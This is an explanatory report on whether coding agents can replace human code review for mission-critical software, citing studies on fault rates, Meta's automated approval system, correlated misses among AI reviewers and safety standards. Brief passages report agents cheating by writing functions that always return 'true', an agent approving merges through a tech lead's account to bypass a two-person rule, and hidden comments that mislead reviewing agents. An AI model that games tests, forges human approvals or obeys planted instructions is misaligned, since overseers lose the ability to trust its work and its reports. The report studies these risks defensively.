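Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could explain. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. These appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's.

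These comparisons are rough. Developers choose which tasks to give to agents and may choose easier ones. About 70% of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. Kraishan also identified reverts by looking for revert messages in later changes to the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone other work.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers what appear to be the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests and reports less favourable results. When developers removed a function or other named element, they typically did so 3 days after an agent had added it, compared with 34 days for elements added by people. The quicker removal could mean that the agents' code was wrong, or only that people who work with agents try out and replace code faster.

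Security tests of language models give worse results than Kraishan's search. Veracode, which sells security testing, has given short programming tasks to more than 100 models, and on average 56% of the results were secure, according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In the latest round, which tested 11 newer models on 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 came first at 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Almost all the code (99.9%) was free of syntax errors, but larger models were barely safer than small ones (Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026)). The average in the first of the four rounds was 55%, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026).

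Veracode's figures cover only models, so they do not show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. The models also wrote one short piece of code at a time, whereas an agent can run tests and a security scan and then correct its work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged Java pull requests and found that, within the same project, those made with agents changed the tests more often than those made by people alone, but it could not establish whether the tests were better. Tests also miss some faults, as the SWE-Proof experiment described earlier showed.

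None of these comparisons is known to include a model released since mid-2026. The latest field data on code authors run to April 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed business software company for 28 months. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but reverts had not become a larger share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality but could easily miss rare, serious faults.

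The first step in the forecast of distrust was that agents would make errors at a lower rate than people. One agent seems to have reached that point on one measure by mid-2025, but another did worse than people on it. A buyer who knew only that "an AI" had written a program would know little about its quality.

### What human reviewers found before agents

Estimates of how many faults human reviewers catch vary widely. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported in 1976 that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. The Space Shuttle team later reached similar figures by combining inspection with other early checks.

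Ordinary review seems to do much worse. The 2015 paper about Microsoft that Monperrus cites is bluntly titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*.

Both findings can be right, because modern review has dropped much of what made Fagan's inspections thorough. Anyone who wants to replace human review of flight software has to show that agents match Fagan's inspectors, which is much harder than matching modern reviewers.

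### Agents and people on the same bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing agents with people on the same bugs. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, used 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change went into the shared code. The other half had got past review and were reported and fixed later.

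Each agent received the original change and a copy of the project from that time. Nobody told it that there was a bug. The agent listed its findings in order of importance, and three language models judged whether any of the first five described the real bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. The average of these two rates is 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

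The 64.2% figure is strong evidence for using agents as reviewers, because the projects' normal checks had missed these bugs. The 79.6% figure is the best evidence for keeping human reviewers, because the agent's first five findings left out one in five of the bugs that a human reviewer had caught. Its first ten findings still left out one in seven.

Yang and colleagues also state that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the researchers' choice to include equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging. The 82.1% adds the agent's 64.2% of the other half, which is 32.1% of all the bugs. Neither figure therefore measures how well people review code. Measuring that would require fresh reviewers to read the same changes without knowing about the bugs.

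The same caution applies to the finding that agents do relatively better on severe bugs and people on maintainability problems. Users tend to report severe bugs and put up with minor ones, so the bugs found after merging were probably more severe to begin with.

The agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further bugs from two very large private codebases. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with only 23% in the private codebases. Finding the other private bugs required knowledge of other files, the product or how the program behaved when it ran. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, during training, but they could not have seen the private code.

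The agents using the six most advanced models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code, and some trusted its author's description of it. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request both described what the code was supposed to do. An agent could make the same mistake with the brake controller if a developer wrote in the pull request that waiting for three readings would not delay a genuine release.

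*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, with the best agents catching about a third of known defects. It used different defects and a different scoring method, so the two results are hard to compare. In the same benchmark, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that saw only the comments could overrate the agent, because they wouldn't show how many defects it had missed.

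Neither paper recommends leaving important changes to agents. Yang and colleagues would skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

### When people and agents review together

Reading an agent's review first has so far helped human reviewers less than one would expect if agents find bugs that people miss. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they took just as long. The reviews drew their attention to the problems the model had flagged. Better models may find more of the serious problems, so this result may not last.

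*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects that had moved from human review to review with agents. Projects often reached decisions faster when agents took part, but the quality of review did not improve. The researchers judged quality by warning signs in the review process and did not count bugs. One sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes, on the theory that this narrows the range of opinions. An agent that reviews every change will always trigger this warning, however good its reviews are, so the result is weak evidence about faults.

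Developers also act on agents' suggestions less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Many of the rejected suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, but developers may also have ignored some good ones.

People do seem to spend longer on code when they think an AI wrote it. In a study similar to the test of distrust proposed earlier, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer on the labelled passages, although their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants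 found.

### How Meta approves changes without a human reviewer

Agents can write code faster than people can review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 106% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. If both averages describe the same developers, the average developer now submits about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51). Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper does not give the figure.

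Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a person and sends the rest to human reviewers. A change by an agent goes through these checks:

1. Track record. Meta's agents often work from standard instructions for a routine job, such as removing unused code. RADAR accepts a set of instructions only if the resulting changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and developers rarely reversed or rejected them.
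2. Fixed rules. People must review any change to open-source code, to code that falls under American financial-reporting law, or to code that already needs extra review.
3. Risk score. A model trained on past changes estimates how likely this one is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 20% continue, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
4. Reading. A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and every part of the change must be of a kind that Meta considers safe.
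5. Delay. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

People's changes can also skip immediate review, but by default only the safest 5% do, a stricter limit than Meta sets for agents' changes. This may be because the agents mostly do routine jobs that Meta has approved in advance, whereas a person might be changing anything. That explanation is more likely than an early form of the distrust of human edits that some forecasters expect.

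RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them by the time the paper appeared. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Experts who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The paper also reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible, and that time spent in review fell by 35%.

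RADAR gets the safest changes, so its low incident rate does not show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. With that score, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one ((60/10) ÷ (40/90)), before anyone has reviewed either. RADAR usually takes a group even safer than the unflagged changes, so careful selection could account for much of the fiftyfold gap. RADAR's figures do show that a large company can identify many changes that hardly need a human reviewer.

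### Approval without reading

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
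| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and gave each change less of it when the work doubled. It is unlikely that they read twice as many changes with the same care, although some approvals without comment may have come from careful reviewers who found nothing wrong.

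The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, which somewhat supports Monperrus's view that human review of routine changes adds little. But automated review expanded over the same months and may have caught faults that people no longer caught. He and his colleagues also warn that many defects and slowly accumulating problems do not lead to reverts.

Some approvals involve no human judgment. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial start-up where more than a quarter of the changes merged under a two-person rule had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In the official record, these looked like ordinary human approvals.

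Public projects show a similar problem. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. When people commented, it was often to instruct an agent, not to assess the code. Researchers who count such comments as reviews will overestimate how much people check.

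Developers report being more diligent. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code. Yet one interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting such code without adequate review. Another, who had built a project with unfamiliar technology, could check what it did but not how the code worked.

### Whether people lose the skill to review

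Agarwal and colleagues suggested that engineers who stop writing code will get worse at reviewing it. In the *Technical Debt Risks* survey, 64.2% of developers named loss of skill as a problem, and the same share said that developers understood AI-generated code less well. *Technical Debt Risks* notes that these answers do not show a measurable change in ability.

Review may also be teaching people less. Half of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) agreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. In the same survey, 71% said reviewers now concentrated on higher-level matters such as a change's purpose and design. Engineers might therefore get better at questioning requirements, which was what the 737 MAX needed, but worse at spotting a wrong starting value like the one in the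 Shuttle's engine count.

A shortage of new engineers could do more harm than any decline in experienced engineers' skills. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. AI may not be the only cause. The review also quotes a warning from Anthropic, which sells coding agents, that junior engineers who rely on AI may not develop the "skills necessary to validate AI-written code". If companies train fewer junior engineers now, they will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, even if current reviewers keep their skills.

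These findings make it plausible that engineers lose reviewing skill, but they do not measure the loss. A direct test would count how many planted faults the same engineers catch each year and compare those who still write code with those who have stopped.

### What applies to mission-critical software

Teams that build brake controllers or flight software change far less code than Meta does, and their procedures include time for inspection, so they are under less pressure to approve changes without reading them. This would change if managers used agents to increase output without hiring more reviewers, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

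Meta's method would work poorly for car software. It depends on hundreds of thousands of past changes to train the risk score, and on engineers being able to reverse a bad change quickly. A car maker has much less data and may have to recall cars to fix a bad change. Meta still uses human reviewers for code that falls under financial-reporting law, so it would be strange to cite RADAR's results as a reason to stop human review of brake software.

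The measured fault rates are also a poor guide to mission-critical software. Yang and colleagues tested five programming languages and Kraishan's security search covered three, but neither included C or Ada, which engineers use for much of the software in vehicles and aircraft. Veracode looked for security flaws, whereas a brake controller is more likely to fail because of a timing error or a faulty sensor.

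Agents' difficulties with private code probably apply to mission-critical software, and may be worse there. Whether a delay of two hundredths of a second matters depends on the tyres, the road and the hydraulics, none of which appear in the changed line. But agents' success in finding bugs that human reviewers had missed is also relevant to mission-critical software, and the Firefox findings support this. Teams working on such software have good reason to add an agent to their existing reviewers now, because a missed fault could kill people and an agent's review costs a few dollars.

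Loss of skill could hurt these teams most, because they need reviewers who know both the code and the machine, and such people are hard to hire.

### A trial with planted faults

The randomised test of human review described earlier would need hundreds of thousands of changes, because serious faults are rare. Researchers could learn much of the same with far fewer by planting the faults themselves:

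1. Several makers of critical software provide private code that no model has seen, along with its requirements and hardware documents.
2. Specialists plant faults based on real ones from the makers' own records, including mistakes in the requirements. They leave some changes untouched, to count false alarms.
3. Separate groups check each change. One consists of engineers who follow a full inspection procedure, one of engineers who review at their normal pace, and one of agents alone. In a fourth group, engineers take over after the agents have finished.
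4. Judges who do not know which group produced a finding decide whether it identifies the fault. They also record how serious the fault is and how long the review took.

About 360 planted faults would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that catches 70% of them from one that catches 60%. The engineers should come across the faults during ordinary work if possible, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Someone would then have to remove every planted fault before release.

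The fourth group would provide the most useful result, the share of faults that people find after agents have done their best. Even if engineers found nothing the agents had missed among the 360 faults, the true share could be as high as about 0.8%. If one real change in 100 contained a fault that could destroy a $100 million aircraft, a human review would be worth up to about $8,000 (1/100 × 0.8% × $100 million). If only one change in 10,000 did, a review would be worth at most about $80, less than the $100 it cost in the earlier example. Makers of critical software would therefore need to know how often agents introduce serious faults, as well as how many the reviewers catch, before they could safely end human review.

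## Whether agents that check other agents miss the same faults

A company that ends human review will probably replace the reviewer with several agents, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This only works if the agents miss different faults. Engineers call it correlated failure when several checkers tend to miss the same faults.

Monperrus admits that an unsure person will usually speak up, while an agent may silently approve a faulty change. His main remedy is to run several agents, perhaps with different models and instructions, and accept a change only when they all agree. He also concedes that an agent may overlook the kinds of security flaw that its own model family tends to write, so he would add specialised models for security. But the evidence he cites is about how many flaws such models find, not whether they miss different ones.

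The aviation rule on independence requires the checker and the author to be different people. This doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Two models trained on much the same text may be more alike than two engineers are.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of serious faults. If their misses are statistically independent, so that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that another will, the three together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If instead half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three overlook, the three together miss about 5% (half of 10%), fifty times as many.

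| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, if half of each one's misses are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second one catches nearly all the faults that extra reviewers can catch. A company could add a hundred more and still miss 5% of the faults.

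### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers tried to build reliable systems from independent parts long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and follows the majority. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish railways turned signals red when their two programs gave different results. Neither arrangement can detect a mistake that makes both programs give the same wrong result.

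In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could use reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

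Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone would make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

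Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on the million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

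Most of the shared failures came when a program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents wrote code that calculated the circle passing through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle can be enormous even though a much smaller one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. Among pairs of programs from different agents where both failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

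Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. In each programming language, programs also failed together on 419 inputs, so the failures that remained after voting were probably the shared ones. None of the accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so a team that happened to choose Codex would have done as well as the best groups without voting.

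*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models, most of them older or smaller. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. This is a bad sign for critical software, because ordinary testing is more likely to miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger.

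### Panels of models

Models also share mistakes when they judge work instead of writing it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about how sentences relate to each other. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

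Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391 on the main set of questions. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

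*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These results weaken Monperrus's proposal less than they seem to, because he would let a single objection, rather than a majority vote, stop a change. All 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the legal questions. Independent models would hardly ever have failed together, but even the best single model failed on 9.5%.

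The drawback of his rule is false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) pooled 20 readings by three model families. At least one reading objected to 48% of the faulty programs, but the same was true of 36% of the correct ones. Having people settle these disputes brings back a lot of human review, and an agent given that job may overrule the only reviewer that was right.

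A common suggestion is to pick reviewers from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this could help. Applied to two reviewers, the share of faults that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the same drop in the correlation between their misses would reduce the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce that share to 2.0%.

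Better reviewers may therefore help more than different ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which would cancel some of the gain.

### Agents reviewing the same code

Few researchers have measured how often AI reviewers miss the same faults in code review itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the documents were code, and the rest were tutorials and scripts for talks. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent (94 × 86 ÷ 150). Two Opus sessions both missed 86, so pairing Opus with GPT-5.4 worked better than running Opus twice. It isn't clear that the improvement came from using a different model,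 since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. Song also could not check some of the records against the models' original output.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave 150 faulty code changes to five cheaper models. For 19 of the changes, none of the models reported anything.

Dong's test included a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and shows more clearly where the shared misses come from. An older model wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Models from six families then read each function forty times in all and never flagged 32 of them. For 25 of those, two models acting as raters judged that the specification did not settle what the function should do. Some of these misses are flaws in the benchmark, since no reviewer could have known the expected answer, but real requirements can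 also have gaps, as those for the 737 MAX did.

A reviewer's instructions also affect how many faults it catches. When Dong told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in a single reading, up from 10. A company that gives all its reviewers the same instructions may therefore cause them to miss the same faults, and changing one sentence may help more than adding another model. The company behind the model also mattered, though less clearly. A stronger model from the same company as the code's author blocked far fewer faulty programs than a rival's model did. But it raised fewer false alarms, and when Dong also counted minor objections, it flagged more of the faulty programs than the rival did.

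Tests written by agents may not provide an independent check either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises research in which test suites written by language models repeated the errors of the model that wrote the code.

Combining different methods seems to give more diversity than combining different models. Dong planted faults in 140 scientific datasets and checked them with a language model and with an ordinary program that applied fixed rules from the datasets' documentation. The program missed 48 and the model missed 75. Both missed the same 28, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent (48 × 75 ÷ 140). The study tested datasets rather than brake controllers, but its result fits the accident record, in which the Therac-20's mechanical interlocks stopped a fault that its software could not. A team that wants independent checks on the brake controller should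 probably combine an agent's review with a proof, a simulation and a test on real ice before it adds a fourth agent.

### How much testing extreme reliability needs

For the most dangerous software, testing the finished program would take far too long to be enough on its own. Engineers have often wanted life-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. If a program fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λt*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be long enough that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. That requires *λt* to be about 3, so the program must run for about three billion hours without failing, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine.

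In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued against relying on tests. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If software just met that target, testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an expected 114 years to produce the first failure.

They also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and use the trend to predict the program's final reliability. Using data from six programs, they estimated that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to show up.

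Computing is much cheaper now. A million simulated brake controllers could complete three billion hours in about four months. But the result would only be as good as the simulation of tyres, sensors and ice, and something would have to judge whether each of the controller's decisions was correct. Any change to the program would put the result in doubt again. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would provide more realistic evidence, but the test would take ten years and expose the drivers to any faults in the controller.

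Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such extreme reliability. If engineers have watched a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, they can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure. To claim better odds, they need other evidence, such as a simple design, a careful review or a proof.

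Butler and Finelli point out that no practical experiment can confirm that programs fail independently at the level needed to support a very low combined failure rate. If three programs each failed in one hour out of every 1,000, and did so independently, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testing each program would take just a few thousand hours. But even a tiny overlap in their failures would make that figure wrong, and detecting the overlap would take about as much testing as the complete system. A company makes the same unconfirmed assumption when it multiplies its reviewing agents' miss rates together and reports the result as a safety figure.

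### Cheating, hidden instructions and altered compilers

The calculations so far treat faults as accidents, but agents sometimes cheat. StrongDM's agents, for example, wrote functions that always returned "true". Gray Swan, a security start-up, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

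The hidden instructions that Monperrus warns about can make several reviewing agents fail at once, because they all read the same change. One instruction might sway them all, even if their ordinary mistakes were independent. Something similar can happen without an attacker, as when the Selenium comment misled every model that Yang and colleagues tested. A person who found a comment addressed to reviewing agents would probably be suspicious. Compilers and proof checkers generally ignore comments, which is another reason to combine different methods.

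Sabotage can also be hidden where no reviewer looks. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds the code that inserts the backdoor to every new version of itself. The saboteur can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source, and anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong.

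Thompson's argument applies to human reviewers as much as to agents, since both usually read source code. It is also a reason not to rely on a single supplier. If one company's model writes the brake software, tests it, reviews it and maintains the tools that build it, a flaw in that model could affect every stage. One defence against Thompson's attack is to build the compiler a second time with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, but this works only if nobody has tampered with both in the same way.

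### Whether human reviewers add diversity

People might be worth keeping as reviewers even if they catch fewer faults than agents, as long as they catch some that agents miss. Some evidence suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the language questions would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

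Kohli's comparison probably makes people look better than they are. The correct answer to each question was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake most of them made would have counted as correct. Neither comparison involved code.

The two missile experiments suggest that people and agents may miss some of the same faults. Later work traced most of the shared failures in the students' programs to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry, and the agents also made mistakes in the geometry. People wrote much of the code and many of the textbooks that models learn from, so people and models probably share some blind spots. The best evidence that people add something to code review is that the strongest agent in the Yang test missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

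Engineers who read an agent's findings before reviewing the code themselves tend to focus on the code it flagged, so they should probably write down their own concerns first.

To measure what human reviewers contribute, researchers need to know which faults every agent misses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that comparing models two at a time cannot reveal this. Suppose that each of three agents misses ten faults out of 100, and that every pair shares five of those misses. If every pair shares the same five, all three agents miss those five faults. But if each pair shares a different five, each fault is caught by at least one agent.

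Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that works even when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers could ask each agent separately whether a change can delay a genuine release of the brakes, and whether it cannot. If two agents accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, because one of the statements is false. Agents that consistently accept only the false statement would still pass, so the check reveals only some shared errors.

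The trial with 360 planted faults could answer the question directly with one more comparison. Suppose three agents all miss the same 40 faults. The researchers would mix these 40 into a larger set of changes and give the set to a fourth agent from another company and to engineers who have not seen the agents' findings. If the engineers normally catch half of all faults, and their misses are independent of the agents', they should catch about 20 of the 40. They may well catch fewer, because faults that three agents miss are likely to be hard for anyone.

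Comparing the engineers with the fourth agent is fairer. If the agent catches 4 of the 40 faults and the engineers catch 16, the engineers would contribute something the company could not get by buying another agent. If both catch the same 4, the company would need some other reason to keep paying people to read the code.

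## What regulators and safety standards require in 2026

A company would need its regulator to accept an agent's review in place of a person's, even if a trial showed that agents catch as many faults as engineers do. In most safety-critical industries, the rules require an independent check of important code. They rarely require a person to read every line, and in aviation and card payments they already let a tool do the check under some conditions.

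### The rules in seven industries

| Industry and standard | What it requires for source code | Who or what may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C | Review or analysis at levels A to C, and neither at level D | Where independence applies, anyone but the developer, or a tool that does an equivalent job |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | Verification of each software unit in the two higher risk classes | The manufacturer chooses the method and the checker |
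| Cars: ISO 26262 | Inspection "highly recommended" at three of the four risk levels | Inspectors who follow a formal procedure, unless the maker justifies another method |
| Railways: EN 50716 | Verification of the code, with a written report | A "verifier", who cannot be the programmer at the stricter levels |
| Nuclear plants: IEC 60880 | Verification of each stage of development, including the code | A team separate from the designers, under separate management |
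| Spaceflight: NASA's NPR 7150.2D | Peer review or inspection of the code named in the project's plans | The author's peers |
| Card payments: PCI DSS | Review of custom software before release | People, a tool or both |

Even at level A, DO-178C requires an independent checker for only three of its six source code objectives: that the code complies with its detailed requirements, that it complies with the architecture, and that it is accurate and consistent. At level B, only compliance with the detailed requirements needs an independent checker. At level C, no source code objective needs one, so programmers may check their own code. LDRA notes that an independent checker doesn't have to work for a different company or report to a different manager.

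An aircraft maker might keep a value like the brake controller's limit of three readings in a separate data file instead of the source code. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) explains that DO-178C added rules for such files in 2011. Where independence applies, one person creates the file, another verifies it, and an independent reviewer confirms that the verification was done properly, so moving the limit out of the code would not avoid review by a second person.

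Car makers have more freedom. Brakes usually fall into the two strictest risk levels of ISO 26262, where inspection is highly recommended. A maker can use another method if it explains how that method meets the same requirement, so it could propose an agent instead without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

Many car makers also follow MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C code. MISRA relaxes some rules for generated code. For example, names that differ only by the letter l and the digit 1 do little harm if nobody will read them. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the 2025 edition moved this guidance to a separate document for code "never read or modified by a human". But Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, says MISRA holds language models' code to the same standard as human-written code, including peer review, because models are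 less predictable than ordinary code generators.

For medical devices, the US FDA recommends more than IEC 62304 requires. In its nonbinding 2002 guidance on software validation, the agency describes inspections and walkthroughs as common ways to evaluate source code, and it prefers independent evaluators where possible, especially for high-risk devices.

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, gives companies the clearest choice between human and automated code review. Human reviewers must not have written the code, and a manager must approve their results. Neither condition applies to automated review, though an authorised person must still approve the change. A payment company could already stop having people read its code without breaking this rule. But PCI DSS is meant to protect card data, and a fault could stop all payments for a day without exposing any.

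### What regulators have said about AI-written code

The European Union's aviation regulator made the clearest statement, in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA (2026) said a company may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

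DO-178C treats ordinary tools the same way. An agent may therefore write flight software now, as long as the usual reviews and tests follow. The aircraft maker would still have to assess the agent's known problems and deal with any that could affect the aircraft's software.

JDA Solutions, an aviation consultancy, found no FAA rule or circular on AI-based aircraft design in its article *BWB and AI* (2026). The firm expects the FAA to hold an AI's output to existing safety requirements and not to accept it as a substitute for engineering judgment. The FAA's policy *Generative AI Tools and Services* makes agency staff responsible for reviewing AI-produced material before they publish it, but it doesn't cover the code that aircraft makers submit.

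Neither agency appears to have published a decision approving or refusing an aircraft product because an agent wrote or reviewed its code.

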